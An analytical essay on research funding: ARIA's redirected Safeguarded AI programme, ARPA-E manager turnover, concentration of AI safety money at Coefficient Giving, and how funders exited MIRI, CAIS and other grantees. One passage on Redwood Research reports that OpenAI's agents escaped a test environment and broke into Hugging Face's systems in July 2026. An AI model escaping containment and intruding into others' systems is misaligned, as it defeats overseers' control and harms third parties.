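| End date | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |

The tools still rest on Dalrymple's original bet that category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine, can be a common language for very different kinds of system. So ARIA explored a new use for the programme but persisted with its main theoretical approach and gave it more money. A good argument for this is that better AI makes proof-checking tools more useful. But the people who chose to keep the approach had worked on it from the beginning, and faster AI progress is not evidence that category theory is the right foundation.

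ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals issued on 20 May, offered £20 million for cybersecurity. ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams", at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build important software and prove it was secure. An independent "red team" would try to break it. The work would run in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building, one for attacks, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. Projects starting in September 2026 could complete about eight cycles by the end of November 2027.

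These cycles apply the model's frequent reviews within each project. A team can move quickly to a harder problem when AI improves, but may also favour problems it can finish in six weeks. Teams can build on targets from earlier cycles, which should reduce that tendency, though ARIA has to approve each new target.

ARIA planned to notify the first successful teams by 31 July and start their projects on 1 September. In a later version of its programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA promises to announce the winners "in the coming months" but names none. By then it was accepting further blue-team applications on a rolling basis and reviewing them quarterly.

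### Fast learning or unstable funding

If AI companies were about to develop the same abilities themselves, ARIA had a good reason to stop, because spending £18 million over two years to duplicate them would have been wasteful. The 2026 call cites a test with 12,504 formal specifications, in which existing AI models had to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in the programming language Dafny but only 27 percent of those in Lean. These results partly support Dalrymple's forecast, but they concern software, and the original programme also needed AI that could model physical systems such as power grids.

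Progress at AI companies also did not provide everything ARIA had wanted from the award, which included a non-profit with strong security and a board committed to the public interest. Ammann's second reason helps explain why ARIA no longer gave such a non-profit priority, but it is a judgment about international politics, which METR's measurements cannot confirm.

ARIA could also have foreseen some of the problem. In its June call, it asked applicants to predict how much general progress in AI would contribute to their results by the end of 2027. Dalrymple said in November that models had beaten his expectations throughout the previous 12 months, and about seven of those months had passed before ARIA opened the call. It may have taken the later models to convince him. But ARIA could have checked whether it still wanted the research before asking for 50-page proposals, or told applicants what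 kind of progress would lead it to cancel.

The late cancellation may not have deprived any applicant of an award. If Dalrymple was right that he would probably have chosen nobody, continuing would have meant interviews and several more weeks of waiting before the same result. Applicants still lost the time they had spent, and outside funders may have spent time considering pledges. ARIA had paid some applicants to prepare, but the others had to cover their own costs. This account comes from the people who made the decision, and applicants may judge the reasons and the losses differently.

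Future applicants may also become more cautious. Suppose, with invented figures, that five equally strong teams compete for an award worth £1 million more to the winner than its next-best opportunity. If a proposal costs £150,000 to prepare, each team expects to gain

0.2 × £1,000,000 − £150,000 = £50,000.

If the teams think the funder is more than 25 percent likely to cancel after they have done the work, they expect to lose money and will not apply. If a shorter proposal costs only £15,000, applying remains worthwhile until the chance of cancellation exceeds 92.5 percent. A funder can therefore keep the option to cancel without deterring applicants, as long as it makes applying cheap or pays for the proposals.

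ARIA asked for much less from applicants in its next call. Blue teams could submit at most five pages, and ARIA now warns that it may make no awards in a given review cycle, pause the call or close it early. The awards are smaller and don't require applicants to found an organization, so a short proposal would have made sense anyway.

Cancelling before ARIA had chosen a winner also did less harm than stopping a year later would have. By then, the new non-profit might have hired dozens of people and depended on ARIA for most of its income. The harm to the first-phase applications teams fell between these two cases. ARIA honoured their contracts, but most lost the chance to use ARIA's money to turn their early work into a finished product.

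### Work that outlasts its manager

A manager who spends 18 months of a three-year term designing a programme will leave halfway through its three-year projects. At ARPA-E, 70 percent of projects changed managers at least once. The National Academies found no significant relationship between a change of manager and either early termination or whether the project finished with green or red status, after allowing for the project's initial size, initial length and type of organization.

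Projects that changed managers were more likely to file a patent application. New managers may have brought useful ideas or contacts. But the comparison adjusted only for each project's initial length, and a project that received an extension had more time both to change managers and to file an application.

Other features of ARPA-E make these handovers easier. Technical contractors stay with a programme when its manager leaves. The agency also sets aside the full cost of a project at the start, because Congress could cut its budget in any year. A new manager therefore inherits a funded project and contractors who know the work. A funder that copied the short terms without these protections might see more projects fail after a handover.

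Fixed terms make it harder to support a line of research that needs several programmes in a row. Each new ARPA-E manager has to propose a programme, so when a project ends, the next manager may prefer a new idea to spending another three years on someone else's. *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by a former acting director of ARPA-E, argues that fixed terms also encourage boldness, because they attract people willing to take risks and remove competition for promotion inside the agency. But Azoulay and colleagues point out that they also make managers less accountable, since a programme's success or failure does not necessarily affect the manager's next job. Managers may also leave before anyone knows whether their programmes worked.

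DARPA deals with this partly through its permanent offices, which can support a field for decades through a series of programmes. ARPA-E's budget is too small and uncertain to do the same, but it can give successful projects more money. Its SCALEUP scheme opened calls in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2024 for technologies that ARPA-E had already funded (Department of Energy, 2025). Applicants must have solved the main problems in proving that their idea works, so a project that still has no proof after three years has to seek funding elsewhere.

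Safeguarded AI's change of director was unusually smooth because Ammann already knew the programme and had helped decide to redirect it, so it gives little evidence of what would happen if an outsider with different views took over. The end of the programme in 2027 will be a harder test. Ammann describes the mathematical tools as a long-term investment and expects other people to develop their most important uses after the programme has finished. Someone will have to maintain the software, agree standards and keep its contributors working together. Under the original timetable, the £18 million non-profit would have taken over the code a few months before the end. In her thesis, Ammann lists how to look after the code as a question that ARIA has yet to answer.

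## Dependence on one large funder in AI safety

Much of the AI safety research done outside AI companies depends on private donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Because Coefficient Giving is such a large funder, groups may consider its opinions when choosing what to research.

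### How much of the money comes from Coefficient

The figures below come from the 1 November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of donors to the field. Many of the figures are the compiler's best guesses from public information. Manifund runs a platform for small grants and is one of the five smaller funders.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | May give in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
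| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m |
| Five smaller funders | $17m | $53m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |
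| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

Economists often summarize a list like this by its effective number of funders,

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …),

where each s is one funder's share of the total. The result is the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. It is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for the 2026 forecast. The compiler of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* remarked in July that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time.

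The 2025 share is a fairly reliable estimate. It includes a Coefficient fund for catastrophic risks in general, and excluding that fund lowers the share to 67 percent. About 14 percent of the money in SFF's row is for other causes, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, but this hardly changes the result. Some money is also counted twice, because Coefficient supports organizations that make grants themselves.

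The 2026 share is much less certain. The $1 billion is what Coefficient has allocated to catastrophic risks, which include engineered pandemics as well as AI. The technology news site TNW reports in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* that Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. AI safety could receive $1 billion only if Coefficient's other causes got almost nothing. Coefficient had published $287 million in grants by mid-October, and Manifund found three more, worth about $240 million, that were missing from the public database. Together, these grants would make up 38 percent of the year's total if the other funders' forecasts are right.

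Those forecasts are uncertain too. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target, and the OpenAI Foundation has not yet published a list of the AI grants it was finalizing in June. The figures also leave out government funding and the AI companies' own research, so Coefficient's share of all spending on AI safety is lower than they suggest.

The table groups money by who chooses the grants, which can differ from who provides it. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, so SFF is less independent of him than the table suggests. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes. Those donors make Coefficient's income safer but do little for a researcher whose idea Coefficient's staff dislike,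 because the same staff choose the grants.

### How dependence can hold a group to its agenda

Individual groups can depend on Coefficient even more than the field does. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organization, raised over $30 million in 2025 from five principal supporters, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces a record of a September 2025 Coefficient grant for $28.7 million over three years. If the announcement counts that whole grant, Coefficient supplied most of the total.

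If Coefficient declined to renew a grant that covered three quarters of a group's $3 million annual budget, the group would have to find $2.25 million a year elsewhere. Other funders may give $852 million in 2026, but only $142 million of that would come from funders that Manifund lists as taking general applications. Most of the rest would come from funders that look for grantees themselves. The OpenAI Foundation, potentially the second-largest funder, offers AI safety researchers no way to apply. SFF takes applications, but its average recommendation in the main 2026 round was about $550,000, so the group would need about four grants of that size.

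It would also need them soon. If the group keeps its other income, it loses $187,500 a month, so a reserve of $1.5 million would last eight months. SFF stopped taking applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later. Some smaller funders decide within days or weeks, but they make much smaller grants.

A group that knows all this will think about it before writing its next proposal. Suppose Coefficient would renew its present line of research with a probability of 80 percent and a new line with a probability of 50 percent. If Coefficient refuses, the group finds another funder with probability r. Its chance of surviving is

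0.8 + 0.2 × r with the present line, and 0.5 + 0.5 × r with the new one.

The new line therefore lowers the group's chance of survival by 0.3 × (1 − r). When r is 10 percent, the drop is 27 percentage points, which few directors would accept. If r is 80 percent and Coefficient's opinion of the new line stays the same, the drop is 6 points, and a promising idea might be worth the risk.

A grant can add to this pressure if it funds a stated plan. The record of FAR.AI's grant mentions a larger technical team, an internship and fellowship programme, and a governance team. This leaves FAR.AI much of the choice of topic, but once a group has hired people for a plan, changing the plan means retraining or dismissing them.

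The group also has to guess the 50 percent figure. If the actual chance that Coefficient would renew the new line is 80 percent, the group has nothing to lose by proposing it, but it will stay with the old line as long as it believes the chance is 50 percent. A funder can therefore discourage work it would gladly have supported. If Coefficient changes its mind about an agenda, groups that persisted with it because Coefficient liked it would have the same reason to drop it, all at about the same time.

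### What people in the field report

The evidence for this is mostly testimony. An adviser to major donors wrote in July 2026 that he had been in strategy meetings where organizations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. He manages a global health fund and did not say whether these were AI safety organizations. He also acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he advises donors for a living and was arguing for more large funders. It is prudent for any organization to ask what its main funder thinks, so how often the answer changed the plan matters more than whether they asked.

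In 2024, Alexander Berger, now Coefficient's chief executive, explained in the forum post *An update from Good Ventures* that Good Ventures was leaving several smaller areas. Berger called such reliance on one funder "a structural risk". Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, replied in the comments that he had worked for years on projects, including SFF and Lightspeed Grants, meant to bring in other funders. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to fund them and had repeatedly discouraged him from working on them.

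Habryka said most of the discouragement came through casual conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them. He was asking for money to cover development and running costs, and he conceded it was "not a crazy decision" to leave these to Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind SFF. Another commenter doubted that a scheme supported by Open Philanthropy would have been independent of it. A refusal to fund the projects is therefore weak evidence that Open Philanthropy wanted to remain dominant. Informal discouragement would matter more, but it is harder to check.

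Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have dissuaded Habryka, and agreed that having Good Ventures as the sole funder made it harder for the field to become more varied. Later in the thread he wrote that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", and said he had not intended this and would try to reduce it. He was relying on Habryka's account of how other people felt, who in context seem to have been Open Philanthropy's own staff. This admission by the main donor therefore doesn't establish how grantees behaved.

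Staff who are unsure what their donor will accept could still affect grantees. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka claimed that from about 2023 or early 2024 a project had to pose an obviously low risk to Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. If he was right, applicants and staff both had to guess what the donor would accept. For example, if applicants held back a fifth of the ideas the donor would have accepted, and staff then turned down a fifth of those they received, the donor would fund only 64 percent of those ideas.

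Clearer public rules would reduce the guessing. A commenter in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a forum thread, argued that a funder this important has to say openly which areas it won't support, so that people can decide whether to work in them. Moskovitz chose to be "less legible" because he had found that each explanation gave critics more to attack.

Anonymous surveys of grantees would be better evidence than these accounts. Researchers could ask groups whether they had dropped or rewritten a project because of what they expected Coefficient to think, then check with Coefficient whether those expectations were correct. They would also have to reach people who never applied. As in the survey of professors about imaginary grants, they could randomly vary the donor's name and keep the amount the same, to see whether the name alone changed what groups said they would do.

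### How one funder can move a field

A dominant funder can also get people to try new work quickly. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a call for proposals in technical AI safety, which covers research on how AI systems work and how to control them. According to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, the call offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, with more available for good proposals. Coefficient Giving reports that Open Philanthropy's technical grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 total is about as much as all the other funders in the table combined gave to AI safety of every kind that year.

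The call explains only part of the increase. Berger says that 2024 had been slow, and that better AI models had made safety experiments easier. His staff concluded that the field already had useful lines of research and mainly lacked money and people. They also changed how Coefficient approved grants under the call, to make grants faster. Only a large funder could have added $111 million in a year, though a smaller one could have reached the same conclusion and made the same changes.

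A funder can spend more without supporting more exploration. In an analysis cited by Longterm Wiki, 68 percent of the $28 million in technical grants recorded for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. A call covering 21 areas may have widened that range, or it may have paid mostly for people already working in those areas, as the NIH's targeted calls seem to do. Sorting the more than 200 grants from 2025 by topic and comparing each with its recipient's earlier papers would help show which happened.

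With a public call, applicants have to guess less about what the funder wants, but the call does little for someone whose idea falls outside its 21 areas. Berger warns against the "strategic funder" who believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. He prefers to keep some of Coefficient's older approach, which is to fund any opportunity that meets a common standard of cost-effectiveness, whatever strategy it follows.

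He also describes how Coefficient at first gave young research centres considerable freedom to explore. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer training programme that students ran as a side project. The first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The letter cites this grant because it succeeded, and gives no count of similar grants that failed.

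Coefficient now has to divide its staff's time between expanding existing groups and helping to start new ones. Berger says new groups take far more work per dollar at first but can do more later. Coefficient did both in September 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invited founders to start AI safety initiatives, and Manifund reports that it came with a list of initiatives Coefficient wanted. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* described encouraging existing grantees to propose bigger plans. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has 75 of the roughly 140 full-time staff working on AI safety at the listed funders, so how it divides their time largely determines how much attention newcomers get.

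### What happened when FTX failed

AI safety briefly seemed to have a second very large funder. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX started the Future Fund in 2022 but went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. Grantees who had already been paid risked having to return the money.

Moskovitz wrote in the 2024 thread that FTX's arrival had felt like the start of a field with several large donors. He had not thought two were enough, but had expected more to follow. Another commenter thought FTX's rapid spending had paid for some bad projects, whose reputation then affected everyone else. A second funder can widen the range of work tried and still fund bad projects.

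The FTX collapse could be a useful test of dependence because the money stopped for reasons unrelated to the quality of the grantees' work. Comparing the grantees with similar groups that had other funders would show how many projects ended, how many staff left the field, and whether the surviving groups moved towards topics that the remaining funders liked. The comparison would be imperfect because FTX grantees also faced a scandal and possible legal claims, and some had short grants that would have ended soon anyway.

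Losing Coefficient would be a much harder test. If a funder with a share s of the money stops giving, the others have to multiply their own giving by

1 / (1 − s)

to replace it. For a funder with 10 percent of the total, that means giving 11 percent more. At Coefficient's 2025 share, the others would have to give 3.6 times as much, and at its forecast share for 2026, 2.2 times.

A financial collapse like FTX's is less likely at Good Ventures. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the foundation already holds about $10 billion, separate from Moskovitz's personal fortune of $11 billion. Even without investment returns, $10 billion would pay for five years of giving at the 2026 rate. Grantees have more reason to worry that the donors will change their minds, as they did about some smaller areas in 2024.

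### Money from AI company shares

New donors may soon reduce Coefficient's share. Anthropic has gone public at a value of $1.5 trillion. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the two companies' listings to create the world's largest charitable organizations. Only part of this money will go to AI safety, and nobody yet knows how much.

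These fortunes rise and fall with the companies' valuations. In March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' promise at $37.8 billion. By the listing, the same promise was worth about three times as much. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.) TNW argues that money for examining AI companies will therefore shrink when their shares fall, just when examining them matters more. But the need for scrutiny depends on why the shares fall. A serious accident would increase it, while a stall in AI progress might reduce it.

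TNW's example is Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked Redwood and METR to investigate, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers. Coefficient had awarded Redwood $36,566,000 in November 2025, and Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million over the next two years.

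Redwood shows how much outside scrutiny can depend on one funder, but it is a weaker example of dependence on AI shares. Coefficient's grant money came overwhelmingly from Facebook. But Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Forbes India put the stake at about $500 million in mid-November. He and Tuna moved it into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025 so that any large return would go to philanthropy, and to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest. They no longer stand to gain personally, but their giving could still grow if Anthropic does well.

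According to TNW, Berger replied that philanthropy can build safeguards faster than government, and that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He also said that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". His reply is a good case for paying Redwood from outside OpenAI. It doesn't resolve TNW's concern about future budgets, which would still depend on share prices if the next large donors hold their wealth in AI companies.

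Coefficient has since adopted a rule that separates its own giving from such gains. In October 2026 it said that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI or biosecurity companies, they will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to Manifund. The rule doesn't apply to other donors. A donor with AI shares could get a similar result by selling them early and putting the proceeds into a fund controlled by independent trustees. Many Anthropic employees can't do that yet because they aren't allowed to sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

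## How philanthropic funders end support for AI safety organizations

A group that gets most of its money from Coefficient is affected by how Coefficient ends its support. A funder that decides to stop has to tell the grantee and choose what to tell the public. It may also look for a successor or pay an exit grant, which gives the organization time to find other money or close in an orderly way. A funder can handle one of these steps well and another badly, for example by paying a generous exit grant without explaining why it is ending support. The cases below all began when Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy.

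### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, was one of the first organizations to work on the dangers of advanced AI. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", highly theoretical research on questions such as how a computer system could reason reliably about its own computations. Open Philanthropy found this work hard to judge, and in 2016 it made an unusual effort to evaluate it. MIRI chose five recent results, and four technical advisers and eight outside academics divided up the reviewing. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours studying the agenda, and staff and advisers then met for a day.

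Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly little progress and that its research agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy could fund. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought the work they reviewed was comparable to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions.

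Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the smaller grant partly because its judgment could be wrong. Few people were qualified to assess the work, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic. MIRI's approach also differed from everyone else's and was less likely to attract other funders. These are good reasons for a funder to explore with a small grant. Open Philanthropy also wanted to recognize MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the problem, and to compensate MIRI's staff for the time spent on the review.

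The funder also wrote that it expected to renew the grant after a year and reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two. To keep funding MIRI after that, it would probably need to see a stronger case for the existing agenda, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or "new positive impact along some other dimension", a condition that almost any success could meet.

| Year | Amount | Term | Average per year | Main reasons given |
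|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.5m | Uncertainty about its own doubts, variety, past contributions |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25m | One very positive review, less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33m | Much the same case as before; a committee set the amount |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.85m | Much the same case as before; a committee set the amount |

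Open Philanthropy awarded the larger grant in October 2017, before the two years were up, after an outstanding machine-learning researcher strongly praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check. This work was one of the five results from 2016, but no outside academic had reviewed it then because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but it had become more confident that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. The one reviewer's enthusiasm therefore had much the same effect as a golden ticket.

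The other reason for the increase was that Open Philanthropy had made more grants in the field, not anything MIRI had achieved. In 2016 it had made few and feared that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. By 2017 it had made several more, so a large grant to MIRI would stand out less.

Open Philanthropy explained the next two increases in much less detail. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it reports that the 2019 grant, which added to the 2017 one, rested on much the same pros and cons as before, and that a committee's combined judgments determined the amount. It gave the same explanation for the 2020 grant, even though that grant paid almost three times as much per year. Combining several people's judgments may produce a sensible figure, but the grantee can't learn from it what it would have to achieve to keep the money. Neither announcement mentions the thorough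 reassessment planned in 2016.

### MIRI abandons its main research

In April 2020, MIRI (2020) announced that the new grant was its largest to date. Together with the remaining 2019 money, the grant would cover about 60 percent of MIRI's expected budgets for 2020 and 2021. Eight months later, MIRI reported in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the research it had been most excited about since 2017 had "largely failed".

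That research, most of it unpublished, looked for a way to build controllable AI without the usual machine learning methods. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong, but progress was too slow given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive. Some researchers left, some tried to rescue the project, and others began new experiments.

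Open Philanthropy's support was at its highest when MIRI gave up its main line of research. This doesn't show that the funder should have foreseen the failure, because as late as December 2019 MIRI thought it was making "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results, and outsiders could see little of the work. But the case for the grants had a weakness, because the review that changed Open Philanthropy's mind in 2017 concerned logical induction, while MIRI was moving its main effort to something else.

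Open Philanthropy's funding may also have made it easier for MIRI to stop the project. The grant was for general support, so MIRI, like an HHMI investigator, could change topic without permission. It also had another year of large payments coming. MIRI cited this support when it decided not to hold a winter fundraiser, and said it would make its case to donors once its plans were firmer. An organization that had to raise next year's salaries that month would have had more reason to describe the project as promising. MIRI's leaders might have been just as frank without the grant, but the case suggests that secure funding need not make researchers persist with a failing idea.

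The end of this funding relationship is harder to date than its beginning. The 2020 grant was for two years, and MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans. Malo (2024) explains in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI made policy and public communication its priority in 2023 because its leaders had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than the leaders expected. By this account, MIRI changed direction because of its view of AI, not because a funder asked it to. The same update includes a dissenting view that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the longer term.

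MIRI (2024) still had just over two years of reserves at the end of that year. MIRI (2025) sought $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years. It raised just over $1.8 million and secured the full $1.6 million match offered by SFF. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported $10 million from Moskovitz himself and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. A large donor can therefore resume support after a gap. But Moskovitz's gift does not necessarily mean that he thought better of MIRI's earlier research, since MIRI was by then mainly doing other work.

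### The Center for AI Safety's exit grant

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a non-profit that does research and advocacy and helps bring people into the field. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* records a general-support grant of $5,160,000 in November 2022, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* records another of $4,025,729 in April 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended a final grant of $1,866,559 in October 2023.

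Open Philanthropy called this an "exit grant" that would provide about one year of operational support. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures, which published its own record of the grant, gave a reason for the exit. Open Philanthropy either learned something important between April and October or had doubts in April that were not apparent from its $4 million grant.

Open Philanthropy's decision to stop funding CAIS probably concerned CAIS in particular, since it greatly increased its technical grants in 2025 and continued to support training for newcomers. If it had lost faith in a whole approach, it should also have stopped funding other groups to pursue it. Open Philanthropy may have thought other groups did the work better, disagreed with CAIS about strategy, or expected CAIS to find other donors easily.

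A year can leave little time to replace a funder. An organization in CAIS's position might have to rely on a funding round as slow as SFF's in 2026, which took over five months. If it also wanted to give staff three months' notice should its application fail, it would have less than four months to find suitable funders and apply, unless it had reserves. HHMI investigators get a two-year phase-down and keep their university posts, but staff at an independent non-profit have no other employer to fall back on.

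Calling the grant an exit grant helps because the organization then knows not to budget for a renewal, and other donors know to expect a funding gap. Open Philanthropy used the term for a $423,500 grant to the Foundation for American Innovation for policy research and advocacy on AI safety, according to Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation*. If a funder lets a grant run out without saying so, other donors may not realize for months that the organization needs money.

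An exit grant also uses money that could have gone to exploring something new. But it may make programme officers more willing to end support, because they don't have to choose between renewing a grant they no longer believe in and putting people out of work immediately.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

Open Philanthropy's staff chose most grants, but Good Ventures could refuse to fund them. In 2024, Good Ventures decided to stop funding several smaller areas of work, or "sub-causes". It wrote in *An update from Good Ventures* that they made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It had already told the grantees immediately affected. It apologized to them and wrote that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work".

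Good Ventures explained that it had expanded too quickly and that each new area took up its leaders' time and energy. It now wanted to fund fewer strategies, chosen because its leaders believed in them more strongly. It stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, acknowledged that it was probably giving up valuable opportunities, and hoped other donors would fund some of them.

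The statement did not list the areas, but people who worked in them identified wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Berger described digital minds as a possible new area that its staff had wanted to explore. The decision therefore also closed off work that researchers hoping to enter that field had not yet started.

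Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, was also affected. Habryka said Lightcone worked on AI safety, but apparently not in a way that Open Philanthropy could still support. He thought the funder was excluding particular methods, associations and conclusions more than reducing its number of priorities. Moskovitz replied that he had first tried narrower cuts, but could not predict from his first impressions which grants he would later regret, so he thought broader cuts were necessary.

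Moskovitz's other comments complicate the assurance about the value of the work. He said he believed all the areas were valuable in expectation, but that the cuts fell where his conviction was low and the potential trouble was high. For example, he had long considered funding insect welfare instead of work on chickens, cows or pigs and was still not convinced, which is partly a judgment about value. He also objected when people reduced his reasons to public relations, and said his attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were more limited than his money.

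A donor in this position could give a large endowment to an independent organization, which would fund the areas the donor didn't want to oversee and protect researchers there from the donor's next change of mind. Moskovitz said he had once proposed this, but colleagues persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible for what the organization did. He gave the example of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. Many people there blamed him for that support, although the grant had paid for unrelated work and he had not voted for the district attorney.

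Other donors replaced only some of the money. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals. Another funder, the Navigation Fund, promised to sustain the insect work through 2026, but several months after Good Ventures withdrew, Rethink Priorities' other projects in these areas still had no secure funding.

Good Ventures later reversed part of the decision. In October 2025 Berger reported that it would again consider recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of grants in right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future, case by case. The reversal makes sense if the donors had left for lack of time or conviction, which can change without new research results. But researchers cannot easily pause their careers, so an area may reopen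 after the people who knew it best have taken other jobs.

### Handing university groups to Kairos

A funder can also stop making a type of grant and arrange for someone else to make it. Open Philanthropy did this when it closed its programme for university groups and passed responsibility for funding most student AI safety groups to Kairos, an organization that helps people enter the field. It had previously passed its grantmaking for effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

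Open Philanthropy said it generally wanted to move small grants to other organizations when it could, but had not previously had a clear candidate to take over these grants. It thought student organizers needed more active support than it had given them, and that Kairos had the team and experience to provide it. It said it had not changed its view of the groups' value.

The assurance is easier to believe here than in the Good Ventures case because the funder arranged for the work to continue. Specialization is also a plausible reason for the handover, since small grants require a lot of staff time per dollar. For students, the change matters mainly if Kairos's preferences differ from Open Philanthropy's. A group that wants to try something Kairos dislikes can no longer apply to Open Philanthropy's programme, which closed on the day of the announcement. If Kairos depended on the same donor,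 the groups would also still depend indirectly on that donor's decisions.

### What funders could say about their reasons

None of the funders in these exits publicly said that a research agenda had failed. MIRI was the only organization to say so, about its own work. A handful of cases cannot show how often funders leave for that reason, especially as they may be reluctant to admit a failure they paid for. But without such statements, researchers have learned little about which approaches don't work from watching who loses support.

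A funder that doesn't explain why it ended support can also mislead other donors. Suppose a funder supports 100 organizations, 20 of which have failing agendas. It drops 10 of those 20 because their research isn't working, and 10 of the other 80 because they take up too much of its staff's time. A donor who sees only the list of 20 exits should think each organization on it has a 50 percent chance of a failing agenda, up from 20 percent. The 10 dropped over staff time would then find it harder to replace the money, although nobody had found anything wrong with their research.

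Researchers elsewhere would also draw the wrong lessons. Some might continue with the 10 failed approaches because nobody had told them about the failures, and others might abandon sound ideas because a similar group had lost its grant. If an organization was dropped after doing unusual research, criticizing an AI company and quarrelling with its programme officer, cautious observers may avoid all three. This caution adds to the chilling effect of relying on one funder. The funder could limit it to whatever caused the exit by giving an accurate reason.

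A funder cannot prevent its exits from being read as criticism by giving reassurance only when it applies. If it told every organization with sound research that the exit did not reflect the value of its work, people would take silence as criticism. Giving all organizations the same assurance would make it meaningless. CAIS received no such assurance, whereas the student groups and the grantees Good Ventures left in 2024 did. But Open Philanthropy had not announced a rule for when it would offer one, so its silence about CAIS is weak evidence of a low opinion.

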